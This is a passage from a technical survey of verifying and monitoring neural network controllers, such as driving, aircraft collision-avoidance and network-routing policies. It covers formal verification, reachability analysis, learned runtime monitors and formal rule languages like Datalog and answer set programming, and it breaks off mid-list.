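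The verifier α,β-CROWN combines these two ideas. It won the 2026 competition, as Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. It tunes the slopes $\alpha$ by gradient ascent, much as one trains a network, and also tunes a second set of numbers, $\beta$, which encode which units the search has fixed on or off. It runs these calculations in parallel on a graphics processor. In the comparison by Marzari and colleagues, many methods performed similarly on an older aircraft benchmark, but on other learned controllers the bound-propagation tools outperformed exact solvers as the number of questions grew.

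### Why the problem is hard

Two ReLUs have four on/off patterns, and 300 have up to $2^{300}$, or about $2 \times 10^{90}$. Verifiers can skip most of these because, in a small region of inputs, many units are always on or always off, and only the undecided ones need splitting into on and off cases. One set of questions in the 2026 competition used networks that a tool called Relusplitter had rewritten to compute the same function with more undecided units, which made the same properties harder to prove.

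No known method avoids exponential growth in the worst case. The problem is NP-hard, so a fast general method for it would also solve a large family of other problems for which nobody has found a fast method in decades. One of these is satisfiability, the question of whether some assignment of true and false makes a logical formula true. Wurm (2025) shows in *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* how to build such a formula into a ReLU network.

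The network has one input between 0 and 1 for each variable, where values above ½ stand for true and values below ½ for false. Let $g$ be the function that cuts a number off at 0 and 1, which a few ReLUs can compute. For each variable $x_i$, the network computes $v_i = g(2x_i - 1)$, which is positive only if the variable is true, and $\bar v_i = g(1 - 2x_i)$, which is positive only if it is false. The formula is a list of $q$ clauses, each of which requires at least one of three such conditions. For clause $j$, the network adds up the three matching values and applies $g$ again to get $c_j$. The output is:

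$$y = \max\big(0,\; c_1 + c_2 + \dots + c_q - (q - 1)\big)$$

The output reaches 1 only if every $c_j$ is 1, which requires an assignment that satisfies all the clauses. The rule "for inputs between 0 and 1, the output stays below 1" therefore holds exactly when the formula has no solution. A fast method for checking such rules would also solve satisfiability quickly.

Wurm studies rules that people extract from a trained network to understand it, which have the same form as feature rules. Checking whether these rules hold of a ReLU network is co-NP-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems in which every "no" comes with evidence that a computer can check quickly. Here the evidence is the on/off pattern of a counterexample. The result covers rules made of intervals or of slanted linear inequalities, rules of the form "at least $m$ of these $n$ conditions", and rules stating that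 an output may only rise when certain inputs do.

Checking a set of rules for contradictions is no easier, since it is co-NP-hard for most of these types. A person could notice that two of the Virginia rules conflict on a right-hand bend, but there is probably no fast general way to find every such conflict in a long rule book. Wurm also proves that no finite set of the first three kinds of rules can completely determine a ReLU network's output unless the network computes a constant, so however many such rules engineers prove, some of the controller's behaviour remains open.

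An engineer who wants to know everywhere the controller fails may need more than a counterexample, but mapping the whole unsafe region is even harder. In the figures Marzari and colleagues collect, an exact method took 6,352 seconds to map this region for a small collision-avoidance controller, while an approximate method recovered 90.8% of it in 12.8 seconds.

### From ACAS Xu to the 2026 competition

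Worst-case results are weak evidence about any particular network, and the field's first well-known success was on a real application, the aircraft collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu. In the version that became a benchmark, 45 small networks turn five numbers about two aircraft, such as their speeds and the distance between them, into scores for five advisories, and the system issues the advisory with the lowest score. Each network has 300 ReLUs in six layers. The Reluplex paper lists ten properties for these networks. One forbids the advisory "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching.

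Together the networks and properties give 186 questions. According to Ladner and colleagues, the original solving times ranged from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. The 2026 competition allowed 116 seconds for each question. By then ACAS Xu was one of the smaller entries among 553 networks and 3,618 questions:

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs that vary | Average time limit per question |
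|---|---|---|---|
| Stability of a drone controller | 275 | 6 | 27 s |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 116 s |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 100 s |
| Aircraft taxiing by camera, with an image generator | 203,000 | 4 | 15 min |
| Images of a car at a given distance | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | 17 min |
| Object recognition (CIFAR-100) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 s |
| Object recognition (VGGNet-16) | 138 million | about 150,000 | 20 min |

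VGGNet-16, with 138 million parameters, is about 10,000 times the size of one ACAS Xu network, but the questions verified for it cover much less of the input space. An ACAS Xu property can cover a wide range of distances and speeds. The VGGNet-16 questions concern slightly altered copies of single photographs, and in the easiest of them only one pixel varies. The α,β-CROWN team deliberately used shallow, narrow vision transformers, which recognise only about 60% of ordinary test images.

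Even with much longer time limits, some questions go unanswered. Kaulen, one of the organisers, ran α,β-CROWN on six image classifiers that he had trained to be easy to verify, with 10,000 questions each and a limit of 1,000 seconds. Of the 60,000 questions, 2,994 timed out, with rates ranging from 1.3% to 14.3% across the networks. One of these networks classified 83.5% of its test images correctly, but the verifier could prove the answer stable under tiny changes to the image for only 66.0%.

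A proof is also only as reliable as the program that produces it. The competition deducts 150 points for a wrong answer and awards 10 for a right one, and two of its benchmarks exist to catch verifiers that "prove" false statements. Rounding can make a proof wrong for the deployed network, because many verifiers calculate with exact real numbers while the network rounds after every operation. An output very close to the limit can therefore fall on one side of it in the proof and on the other in the car. Ladner and colleagues tightened the rules for such borderline cases in 2026 but acknowledge that the problem remains.

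### From one decision to a whole run

A step-wise proof of the van rule would not exclude the crash described earlier, in which the car hits the van although every action obeys the rule. To exclude it, a verifier has to follow the car and its surroundings through time. It starts with a set $R_0$ of initial states and repeatedly calculates a set that contains every state the system could reach one step later:

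$$R_{k+1} \;\supseteq\; \{\, D(s, f(s)) \;:\; s \in R_k \,\}$$

Here $D$ is the environment model, which gives the next state for each state and action. If none of the sets contains a collision state, no run starting in $R_0$ reaches one within the period examined.

Cai, Fan and Bak (2024), in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, apply this to an emergency braking system that approaches a stopped vehicle. The state is the distance $d$ and the speed $v$, and a step lasts $\Delta t = 0.05$ seconds:

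$$d_{k+1} = d_k - v_k\,\Delta t, \qquad v_{k+1} = v_k - b_k\,\Delta t$$

where $b_k$ is the deceleration that the controller causes. (The controller works from camera images, but a second network that draws an image for each distance takes the camera's place.) The model contains no wet road, no worn brakes and no vehicle ahead that starts to reverse. A proof based on it does not apply to a car in any of those situations.

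The other difficulty is that each calculated set is somewhat larger than the true one, and the excess accumulates. Cai and colleagues divide distances from 0 to 60 m and speeds from 0 to 30 m/s into a grid of 100 by 100 cells. In the cell with distances from 59.4 to 60 m and speeds from 0 to 0.3 m/s, the car is almost stationary and far from the obstacle. It can move at most 1.5 cm in one step, but this takes some of its states into the next cell, and the method then counts that entire cell as reachable. The same thing happens at each step, so after 99 steps, or about five seconds, the calculated set reaches the obstacle, although a real car at that speed would have moved no more than 1.5 m.

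With this method, the verifier could not prove any cell safe. Cai and colleagues then joined copies of the controller and the dynamics into one network that covers several steps, so that the analysis rounds to whole cells less often. The verifier proved 384 of the 10,000 cells safe with two steps at a time, and 2,669 with three. Simulations had found collisions from 3,463 cells, which left 3,868 undecided. With more than three steps, the combined network took too long to verify.

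They also found that a slower controller was easier to verify but slightly more dangerous. When it acted 5 times a second instead of 20, simulations showed collisions from 4.4% more cells. But the car moved further in each step relative to the size of a cell, and the undecided share fell from 38.7% to 3.5%. An engineer who judged designs by how much the verifier could prove would therefore choose the more dangerous controller.

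Proving a certificate avoids the need to step through time. A certificate is a function that marks out a set of collision-free states, together with a proof that no single step leads out of the set. A run that starts in the set therefore stays there, however long it lasts. Some systems check certificates during operation instead of before deployment. The proof has to cover every state in the region of interest, and it still requires a model of the environment. The certificate benchmark in the 2026 competition gives an idea of the scale reached so far, with two to six state variables and networks of 1,000 to 4,000 parameters. Marzari and colleagues add that closed-loop methods have no standard benchmarks, which makes their progress hard to judge.

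### "A pedestrian is ahead" in pixels

In ACAS Xu, the condition "an aircraft is directly ahead and approaching" is easy to write as a range for each input, because the network's inputs include the distance and the angles. A controller that works from camera images has no such inputs. A pedestrian ahead may be a child or an adult, in a raincoat or on crutches, seen at dusk or half hidden by a parked van. The images of all these cases form a region $X$ in the space of possible pixel values, but nobody can write a formula for it. Cai and colleagues make the same point about a car 5 metres ahead.

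This problem is easier for a monitor, which only has to determine whether a pedestrian is ahead in the current image, than for a verifier, which needs a description of every image that shows a pedestrian ahead.

The usual workaround is to start from one photograph and let each pixel vary a little. For the vision transformers in the competition, the permitted change is 1/255 of the brightness range. A proof then shows that noise this faint cannot change the network's answer for that photograph. It does not cover a different pedestrian, or the same one a step further to the left. Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025) observe in *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* that a slight turn of the camera can change every pixel, and that pixel ranges wide enough to allow for this exclude almost nothing. One benchmark in the 2026 competition derives its pixel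 ranges from camera movements, but only movements on the order of a hundredth of a millimetre.

### Three replies

Some researchers replace the camera with a generator, a network trained to produce the image for a given state. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* introduced this approach for an aircraft that steers along a runway using pictures from a camera on its wing. The generator takes the aircraft's sideways position, its heading error and two extra numbers for other variation, such as how much of a dash in the centre line is visible. It outputs an image of 8 by 16 grey pixels. The generator and controller together form one network with four inputs instead of 128, which ordinary closed-loop methods can handle. The analysis proved that the aircraft stays on the runway from any starting position on it if its initial heading error is reasonably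 small. It also proved that the aircraft reaches a zone near the centre line within 16 seconds if its initial heading is within 10 degrees of straight.

The proof covers every image that the generator can produce, but it can't show whether a real camera could produce others. The researchers trained the generator on 10,000 simulated images from a single 200-metre stretch of runway. They checked how well it covered those images by calculating the distance from each one to the nearest image the generator can produce. This check is sensible, but it can't detect anything missing from the training images, such as rain, snow or another aircraft. The researchers also narrowed the range of the two extra numbers before the proof because the generator produced flawed images near the edges, so the final guarantee partly depends on a judgement about which images looked right.

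Instead of using a learned generator, Estornell and colleagues divide the scene into objects and describe how each one moves in the image as the state changes. For a two-part robot arm, the first part rotates about a fixed point, and the second rotates about the end of the first. If the first joint's angle is between 45 and 50 degrees, the method calculates lower and upper limits for every pixel as linear functions of the angles. It then passes these limits through the controller and the equations of motion. In three standard control tasks with colour images of up to 100 by 100 pixels, the method produced reliable bounds on the system's state several steps ahead. For the largest images, calculating the pixel limits alone took between 4 and 26 seconds per step, depending on the task. The bounds on the state loosened with every step and were somewhat looser for larger images.

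These bounds hold for every image that the drawing formula produces from the given states, with no gap due to training, but the formula has to be exact. The method needs a known state, known dynamics and a scene that divides neatly into objects. A simulated arm on a blank background meets these conditions, but a street with reflections, shadows and people who bend as they walk does not. Estornell and colleagues consider the method well suited to simulators and say that real-world use would need further guarantees.

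A different approach is to verify a simpler copy of the network. Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, trained decision trees to imitate the controllers of a team of simulated drones. A decision tree reaches its output through a series of yes-or-no tests on features, such as whether the nearest target is within a certain distance, so it amounts to a large set of feature rules. Trees given the drones' 14 raw observations chose the same action as the network 78.2% of the time, compared with 97.9% for trees given 50 features designed by the researchers. The observations are numbers such as positions and velocities on a 20 by 20 grid, so the method has not yet been tested on camera images.

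For five drones, a model checker calculated a collision probability of 0.3% per mission, below the limit of 1%. This result is about the trees. Farooq and Iqbal also derive what it implies for the networks in the worst case. If tree and network disagree on a fraction $\varepsilon$ of decisions and a mission has $H$ steps, then:

$$p_{\text{network}} \;\le\; p_{\text{tree}} + H\varepsilon \;=\; 0.003 + 200 \times 0.021 \;\approx\; 4.2$$

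A probability cannot exceed 1, so the bound provides no information, as they acknowledge. The 2.1% disagreement rate amounts to about four disagreements per mission, any of which could in principle cause a collision. They therefore ran the original networks through 10,000 simulated missions and observed a collision rate of 0.2%. This result is reassuring, but it comes from testing, and the proof was meant to provide a stronger guarantee than testing can.

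The figure for the trees is partly an estimate. The model checker examines two drones at a time and relies on a statistical model of how the others behave, fitted to 1,000 simulated missions. For seven drones, Farooq and Iqbal put the worst-case error from this source at 1.68 percentage points. Adding that to their calculated 0.41% gives about 2.1%, which is over the 1% limit, although they state that the total remains well below it.

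## The case for monitors learned from data

Written rules and proofs both start from a requirement that somebody has thought of. Supporters of learned monitors doubt that people can think of enough requirements. LabGuard, for example, had no type of check for a reaction that gives off heat, and far more unexpected things can happen on a road than on a laboratory bench.

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) gives a more basic reason for doubt. Engineers often turn to machine learning because nobody can fully specify the task, in which case they will probably also struggle to list all the ways of failing at it.

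A monitor learned from data may detect failures that written rules miss. Dario and colleagues study a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. The network's written operating conditions include a distance of 0.08 to 3 nautical miles, a roll of at most 10 degrees, and clear weather. Their rule-based monitor can test the aircraft's position and attitude, but it can't test for clear weather because the data set has no weather reading. When they add fog, blur or noise to the test images, this monitor doesn't detect the change. But fog changes the brightness of an image, the number of visible edges, and the values inside the network, and a monitor can learn the normal range of each from the training images.

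(Engineers also train networks to recognise features that people have named, or to serve as barrier certificates, but in those cases a person has still chosen what to check.)

### Storing which neurons fire

*Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka, 2018) describes an early monitor of this kind. It reads the outputs of one layer of ReLUs near the end of a classification network. For each input, it records the layer's activation pattern, a string with a 1 for each unit whose output is above zero and a 0 for each of the others.

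After training, the engineers feed the training data through the network once more. For each class, they store the patterns of all the inputs that the network classified correctly. During operation, the monitor compares each new pattern $p$ with the set $Z_c$ of stored patterns for the class $c$ that the network has just chosen. It raises an alarm if

$$\min_{q \in Z_c} H(p, q) > \gamma$$

where the Hamming distance $H$ is the number of positions in which two patterns differ, and $\gamma$ is a tolerance that the engineers choose.

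Suppose the monitored layer has four units, the class is "vehicle ahead", and the training data produced only the patterns 1100 and 1101. With $\gamma = 1$, three new inputs would give these results:

| Outputs of the four units | Pattern | Distance to 1100 | Distance to 1101 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1, 0.7, 0, 0.3 | 1101 | 1 | 0 | accepted |
| 0, 1.4, 0, 0.9 | 0101 | 2 | 1 | accepted |
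| 0, 0, 1.8, 0.6 | 0011 | 4 | 3 | alarm |

The distance between on/off patterns is meaningful because each pattern has its own linear formula inside the network. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) includes a proof that switching a single unit changes that formula only by a matrix of rank one. A small distance therefore indicates that the network processes two inputs similarly, but not that the inputs look alike, since very different images can produce nearly the same pattern.

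Cheng and colleagues tested the monitor on a network that reads handwritten digits and gets 1.19% of them wrong. The last column below follows from their figures:

| Tolerance $\gamma$ | Images that raised an alarm | Alarms where the network was wrong | Share of all errors that raised an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.66% | 10.7% | 69% |
| 1 | 2.01% | 21.9% | 37% |
| 2 | 0.60% | 31.7% | 16% |

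With a wider tolerance, each alarm is more likely to signal a real error, but the monitor misses more errors. Even at the widest setting, the network was right in about two thirds of the cases that raised an alarm. A monitor for stop signs did better, with 54.5% of its alarms raised on misclassified images at $\gamma = 3$.

Later monitors store ranges of neuron values instead of on/off patterns. *TERMon* (2026) reduces a network's behaviour to eight numbers so that hardware can check the ranges.

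### Unfamiliar is not the same as wrong

Cheng and colleagues stress that their monitor's alarms are always genuine, in the sense that the new pattern is further than $\gamma$ from every stored pattern. They argue that this certainty makes the monitor easier to certify than a statistical detector. But a driver or regulator wants to know whether the network is making a mistake, and an alarm guarantees only that the pattern is unfamiliar.

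Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, measured how many of an image classifier's errors a detector of unfamiliar images would miss. They mixed the classifiers' normal test images with unfamiliar ones: pictures of things outside the network's categories, pictures with altered brightness or blur, and pictures that an attacker had manipulated. They knew which images were unfamiliar, so they could simulate a perfect detector. In most of the tests with new categories, even this detector missed more than 7% of the network's errors, because those errors were on familiar images. It missed more in the tests with altered or manipulated pictures.

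The detector also rejected many correct answers. One network classified 93.7% of normal images correctly, and 80.4% after a moderate increase in brightness. A monitor that rejected all the brightened images would discard about four correct answers for every error it caught.

The same holds on the road. A car that brakes properly for the first horse-drawn cart it encounters may set off an unfamiliarity alarm without breaking any rule. Accelerating towards a stopped van may produce a familiar pattern, especially if the car learned to do so in training.

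### Estimating the chance of a coming failure

A failure predictor learns from how earlier runs ended. In *SMARLA*, Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues (2023) built one for controllers that learn by trial and error and assign a Q-value to each available action. The Q-value is the controller's estimate of the total future reward from taking that action now. The monitor uses only these estimates as input, with no direct data about the road or the other cars.

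1. It divides each Q-value by a step size $d$ and rounds up. With $d = 0.2$, a state with the values 0.93 and 0.41 becomes (5, 3), and so does a state with 0.97 and 0.55. In a simulated highway task, this reduced 115,730 distinct states to 136 groups.
2. It keeps a list of which groups the current run has visited so far, without recording their order.
3. A random forest, which averages the votes of many small decision trees, turns the list into a probability that the run will end in a violation. Zolfagharian and colleagues trained it on 2,200 to 4,000 runs per task, each labelled safe or unsafe.
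4. The monitor raises an alarm when the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for this probability reaches 50%.

They tested the monitor on 1,000 new runs in each of three simulated environments:

| Environment | Violation | Violations predicted | False alarms (share of safe runs) | Average warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-Pole (balancing a pole on a cart) | cart leaves its permitted range | 99 of 99 | 11 (1%) | 104 steps |
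| Mountain-Car (rocking a weak car up a hill) | car crosses the left border | 132 of 132 | 2 (0.2%) | 74 steps |
| Highway Driving | collision | 40 of 59 | 46 (4.8%) | 3 steps |

The first two are textbook exercises in which two or four numbers describe the whole state. The highway task is the closest to real driving. There, the monitor missed 19 of 59 collisions, and about half of its alarms were false. Three steps may be enough for an emergency stop, but in some runs the warning came only one step before the crash.

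Still, a predictor could warn of the crash that the van rule permits, in which the car brakes too late and too gently. If enough training runs with such braking ended in crashes, the predictor could raise the alarm well before the 10-metre mark. In one of the highway runs, the estimated risk began to rise at step 12, as the car approached a slower vehicle, and passed 50% two steps later.

This approach needs many recorded failures. The highway monitor learned from 222 unsafe runs, which are easy to produce in a simulator but would be unacceptable on a road. The approach also requires a controller with Q-values and a short list of actions, so it would not work without changes on a network that outputs a steering angle.

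Learned monitors can also misjudge rare dangers. Skurka, Junges and colleagues (2026) tested them on simulated landings and robot encounters in *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring*. Monitors trained directly on recorded observations were less accurate than monitors that first learned a probabilistic model of the system. Even the model-based monitors could be badly wrong in situations that rarely occurred in training, and they sometimes rated a high-risk run as low-risk. Skurka and colleagues therefore gave each probability in the model a range, wide where data was scarce, and had the monitor assume the worst value in it. This nearly always overestimated the risk, which is safer than underestimating it but causes more false alarms. On the largest models, none of the learned monitors came close to the ideal estimate.

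### Rules from a search for worst cases

Some learned monitors produce conditions that people can read. In *Worst-Case Discovery and Runtime Protection for RL-Based Network Controllers*, Hè, Jin and Apostolaki (2026) describe REGUARD, which does this for controllers of computer networks. They applied it to Pensieve, which picks the quality of streamed video; Sage, which decides how fast to send data; and Park, which distributes jobs among servers.

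REGUARD first searches for conditions in which the controller does much worse than it could have done. Looking for low performance alone would mostly turn up network outages, in which every method fails. Hè and colleagues instead maximise the regret:

$$R(e) = J(\pi^*_e;\, e) - J(\pi;\, e)$$

Here $e$ is a sequence of network conditions, $J$ is the total reward, $\pi$ is the controller, and $\pi^*_e$ is the best available method for those conditions. In practice, $\pi^*_e$ is usually approximated by running several established hand-written methods and taking the best. In one scenario with a fast link and occasional packet loss, Sage sent 94% less data than BBR, a standard method. In their worst cases, the three controllers lost 43% to 64% of the achievable performance.

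The system then compares the two runs step by step. Where the better method did something different, it labels the controller's state "back off" or "push harder", and where the comparison is unclear, "abstain". A rule learner looks for combinations of simple conditions that predict these labels. Each condition compares one measurement with a percentile of its values in normal traffic. One of the rules for Park is:

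$$\begin{aligned} &JobSize \le p_{25} \;\wedge\; GapToMin_1 > p_{25} \\ &\wedge\; PostLoad_9 \le p_{25} \;\wedge\; StdLoad > p_{25} \;\Rightarrow\; Risky \end{aligned}$$

In words, the rule describes a situation in which a small job arrives, slow server 1 has more work than the least busy server, fast server 9 would have little work even after taking the job, and the load is uneven. Further rules then list the servers that Park may use, which amounts to an allowed set $Q$. The rule captures a real flaw in Park, which in the worst cases sent 76.3% of all jobs to server 1, although at least one fast server was idle at 98% of the decisions.

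The first round of rules removed 79% to 85% of the performance gap. Hè and colleagues repeated the search against the protected controller and relearned the rules from all the evidence. After three rounds, Sage's worst-case loss had fallen from 63.8% to 3.8%. Performance in normal traffic improved slightly, whereas retraining Sage on difficult cases made its normal performance much worse.

A search like this proves that the controller can do at least as badly as the worst case found. It gives much weaker evidence that nothing worse exists, because the strength of that evidence depends on how thorough the search was and how good the comparison methods are.

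### Thresholds from recorded behaviour

REGUARD learns from failures, while *EvoPlan* (Nukapotula, Moosavi and colleagues, 2026) starts from recordings of acceptable behaviour. It fits a formula to them in signal temporal logic, a version of temporal logic for measured quantities that also yields a margin $\rho$. If the rule is "always keep at least 0.48 m clear" and the closest approach in a run was 0.60 m, the margin is 0.12 m.

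Good examples alone do not show which limits matter, since a formula that is always true fits them perfectly. Nukapotula and colleagues therefore distort each recording to create bad examples, for instance by making the vehicle speed or tailgate. A distortion specifies only which direction is worse, without a threshold. A language model then proposes changes to the formula $\Phi$, and the search keeps those that increase

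$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{recorded}}\,\rho(\tau, \Phi) \;-\; \lambda_1\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{distorted}}\max(0, \rho(\tau, \Phi)) \;-\; \lambda_2\,\text{complexity}(\Phi)$$

The first term rewards formulas that the recorded runs $\tau$ satisfy by a wide margin, the second penalises formulas that distorted runs also satisfy, and the third keeps the formula short.

The search recovered a rule to stop at red lights, minimum distances to other vehicles, and speed limits that depend on the lane from driving logs. It produced 17 conditions from recordings of people steering robots along pavements. One requires a clearance of at least 0.6 m unless three or more people are nearby, in which case a general minimum of 0.48 m applies. The thresholds seem to come from the recordings rather than the distortions, because making the distortions up to 16 times larger moved the thresholds by a median of 0.6%.

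Nukapotula and colleagues used the formulas as shields. In simulated driving, collisions fell from 14 to 4 and red-light violations from 13 to 3, while completed routes fell from 32 to 30. In 1,839 simulated indoor walks among people, the share that ended in a collision fell from 38.1% to 18.5% for one controller and from 30.1% to 5.2% for another, with almost no change in how often they reached the goal.

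The pavement formula is much less impressive as a detector. It recognised only 51.8% of 1,696 simulated contacts with people and raised false alarms in about 22% of the periods without contact. The shield does better partly because it predicts five steps ahead and intervenes only when a person or vehicle is close.

### What an alarm establishes

| Monitor | What an alarm establishes |
|---|---|
| Written feature rule | The action broke a stated requirement, provided the features are correct |
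| Activation patterns | The network's internal pattern is unlike those stored from training |
| SMARLA | Runs that resembled this one often ended in a violation |
| REGUARD | The state matches a condition in which the controller tends to do worse than another method |
| EvoPlan | The movement lies outside limits that fit recorded behaviour |

Only the first alarm means that the controller broke a requirement. A car with a predicted collision risk of 60% may still brake in time. Park breaks no rule by sending a job to a slow server, though the job takes longer. A robot that passes 0.55 m from a lone pedestrian violates the mined formula but may not violate any instruction it was given.

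People who write rules by hand consider the opacity of learned monitors a serious defect. An engineer can dispute a written rule, and a court can apply it, but neither can do much with a warning such as "pattern 0011 is unfamiliar". Dario and colleagues, who favour combining the approaches, agree that rules over neuron values are opaque and that engineers can verify and certify a rule-based monitor. Engineers also have to rebuild a learned monitor when the controller's weights change, because the activation patterns and Q-values change too, whereas the handwritten van rule stays the same.

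The rule writers can also question whether learning avoids the need for foresight. For SMARLA, somebody had to define which runs count as unsafe. The operators who use REGUARD decide which network conditions the search may consider. In EvoPlan, people chose most of the distortions, and their choice affected what the formula could detect. Including distortions that involved speed and movement improved its detection of such behaviour, but when Nukapotula and colleagues withheld them all, only 10% of that improvement remained. For behaviour unsuited to the density of a crowd, the figure was 4%.

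Yet the thresholds in hand-written rules are also chosen by hand, a weakness that data could help to fix. For example, one could fit the 7-metre threshold in "do not stop without cause" to recordings of where drivers actually stop, and the rule would be just as readable.

### Machines propose, people approve

Many researchers therefore want machines to suggest rules and people to decide on them. EvoPlan accepts a formula only if it passes three automatic tests and a human reviewer can interpret it. In *Combining Runtime Monitoring and Machine Learning with Human Feedback*, Lukina (2023) proposes a monitor that reports violations to human operators, who may change the specification after inspecting a failure, and then adapts to the change.

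Once the operator of a delivery robot adopts "keep 0.6 m from a lone pedestrian" as policy, an alarm under that rule now means the robot has broken a requirement, wherever the number came from. The reviewer then has to ask whether 0.6 m is a good limit. That can't be determined from the recordings, because they show how people steered robots, including any habits that made pedestrians uncomfortable.

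A rule that is easy to read can also be hard to judge. One of REGUARD's rules allows Park to use server 7 if server 9 has little work, server 2 would still have little after taking the job, and the average load and its spread are low. It contains no condition on server 7 itself, and an operator may not be able to tell whether it reflects something real about the system or an accident of the training data. After each round, Hè and colleagues repeat the worst-case search with the rule in place, which at least shows the operator what failures remain.

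## Which safety requirements can be written as feature rules

Whether people can write adequate rules depends partly on the language they use. The van rule needs one distance, one limit and two tests of position. "Give way to whoever reached the junction first" also needs a record of the order of arrival, and "drive with reasonable care" may not be expressible in any formal language. Logicians have built a series of increasingly expressive languages, and a rule writer can pick the simplest one that can express the requirement.

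### Thresholds, "some" and "every"

The simplest features compare a measurement with a number. Manas and Paschke, in *Legal Compliance Checking of Autonomous Driving with Formalized Traffic Rule Exceptions*, translate parts of German traffic law this way. In their version, a car has stopped if its speed is between −0.1 and 0.1 m/s, and a stop line is "in front" if it is at most 1 metre away in the same lane. Their rule for red lights is:

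$$at\_intersection \wedge red\_light \;\Rightarrow\; in\_front(stop\_line) \wedge stopped$$

If a car counts as being at the intersection while it waits 1.5 metres short of the line, it breaks this rule.

A fixed list of measurements is awkward when the number of road users keeps changing. First-order logic adds variables that stand for objects, together with "some" ($\exists$) and "every" ($\forall$). The van rule already used "some", since one object close ahead was enough to trigger it. A rule for turning left across oncoming traffic might need both:

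$$clear \;\Leftrightarrow\; \forall l\,\big(oncoming(l) \rightarrow empty(l) \vee \exists x\,(first\_in(x,l) \wedge stopped(x))\big)$$

$$\lnot clear(s_t) \;\Rightarrow\; a_t \neq \text{turn left}$$

In words, the car may turn left only if every oncoming lane is empty or has a stopped vehicle at its head. A scene contains finitely many objects, so the monitor can check each lane and the vehicles in it. The formula stays the same whether there is one oncoming lane or four.

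### Definitions that refer to themselves

A first-order formula can follow only a fixed number of links from one object to the next. It can express "lane B comes directly after lane A" or "lane B comes two lanes after lane A", but no single formula covers "lane B is reachable from lane A" for routes of every length. Datalog, a rule language from database research, can express this because its definitions may refer to themselves:

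```
reachable(A, B) :- leads_to(A, B), open(B).
reachable(A, C) :- reachable(A, B), leads_to(B, C), open(C).
```

The sign `:-` means "if" and a comma means "and". Suppose that lane 1 leads to lane 2, lane 2 to lane 3, and lane 3 to lane 4, which is an exit from some road works. The top line yields the pairs (1, 2), (2, 3) and (3, 4). The line below it then adds (1, 3), (2, 4) and finally (1, 4), and the program stops when it finds nothing new. With this relation, an engineer can write a rule against driving into a dead end:

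```
way_out(A) :- exit(A).
way_out(A) :- reachable(A, B), exit(B).
violation  :- entering(A), not way_out(A).
```

If workers close lane 3, the program can no longer derive a way out of lane 1, so a car that enters lane 1 breaks the rule.

In these rules, "not" follows the usual Datalog convention that a statement counts as false if the program cannot derive it. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026), which uses Datalog to decide what software agents may do, describes this convention. If the map lacks the link from lane 3 to lane 4, the monitor treats lane 3 as a dead end and raises a false alarm. It also treats a vehicle that the sensors have missed as absent, which can hide a violation.

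Mirani's *Towards Incorporating Normative Requirements In Autonomous Systems Using Datalog* describes a tool that generates monitors of this kind for robots. One group of rules derives what the robot ought to do, such as calling for support when the temperature exceeds 30 degrees. Another rule reports a violation if the robot ought to call and the monitor has not observed a call. The tool cannot yet represent time, so it cannot express requirements such as "call within five minutes" or "visit these rooms in this order".

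### Exceptions and priorities

Traffic rules are full of exceptions. Manas and Paschke extend their red-light rule to cover a priority vehicle, such as an ambulance, coming up behind the car:

$$\begin{aligned} at\_intersection \wedge red\_light \;\Rightarrow\; &(in\_front(stop\_line) \wedge stopped) \\ \vee\; &(priority\_vehicle\_behind \wedge crossing\_stop\_line) \end{aligned}$$

This formula allows the car to make way but does not require it to, so a car that stays at the line still satisfies the upper half. Manas and Paschke nevertheless call staying there a violation because, in their test scenario, the priority vehicle then hits the car. To catch this, the monitor would need another rule that requires the car to move.

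People usually state exceptions with "unless", which can be ambiguous when one exception follows another. An example is "If the light is red, stop, unless an ambulance is behind you, in which case cross the line slowly, unless a pedestrian is on the crossing, in which case sound your horn." Suppose there is a pedestrian but no ambulance. If the last "unless" applies to the whole sentence, the car must sound its horn. If it applies only to the ambulance exception, the car must stop. Mirani notes that published work uses both readings. Mirani chooses the one in which the last exception overrides everything before it, but the logical formula in the same paper implements the other, which a safety officer who approved the sentence would have no reason to suspect.

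Answer set programming deals with exceptions by ranking requirements. It is a rule language in which a solver looks for sets of statements that fit all the rules, and it supports defaults, hard constraints and preferences. Bankosegger, Eiter and Oetsch (2026), in *Answer-Set-Programming-based Abstractions for Reinforcement Learning*, use it to speed up learning. Their rules map a whole class of states to a set of admissible actions, which is also the form of a feature rule. The ambulance case could look like this:

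```
1 { do(stop); do(cross) } 1.
:~ do(cross), red.               [1@1]
:~ do(stop),  ambulance_behind.  [1@2]
:~ do(cross), pedestrian_ahead.  [1@3]
```

The top line requires exactly one of the two actions. Each line below it puts a penalty of 1 on an action in a certain situation, and the number after the `@` is the penalty's priority. With a red light and an ambulance, crossing has a penalty at priority 1 and stopping has one at priority 2, so the solver selects crossing. If a pedestrian is also on the crossing, it selects stopping. The monitor raises an alarm when the controller's action differs from the solver's. If the engineer had written the penalties as hard constraints, the car would have no allowed action when there is both a red light and an ambulance.

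### Proving that an action is forbidden

Neufeld and three colleagues took a different route in 2021 with the normative supervisor, a program that runs beside a learned controller and reasons about what it may do. Neufeld (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, explains how it judges a single state-action pair. The supervisor uses defeasible deontic logic, which is a logic of obligations and permissions in which a rule can hold by default and give way to an exception. Neufeld's example is a set of four norms:

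- A car must not proceed at a red light.
- Turning right counts as proceeding.
- A car may turn right at a red light if it is safe to do so.
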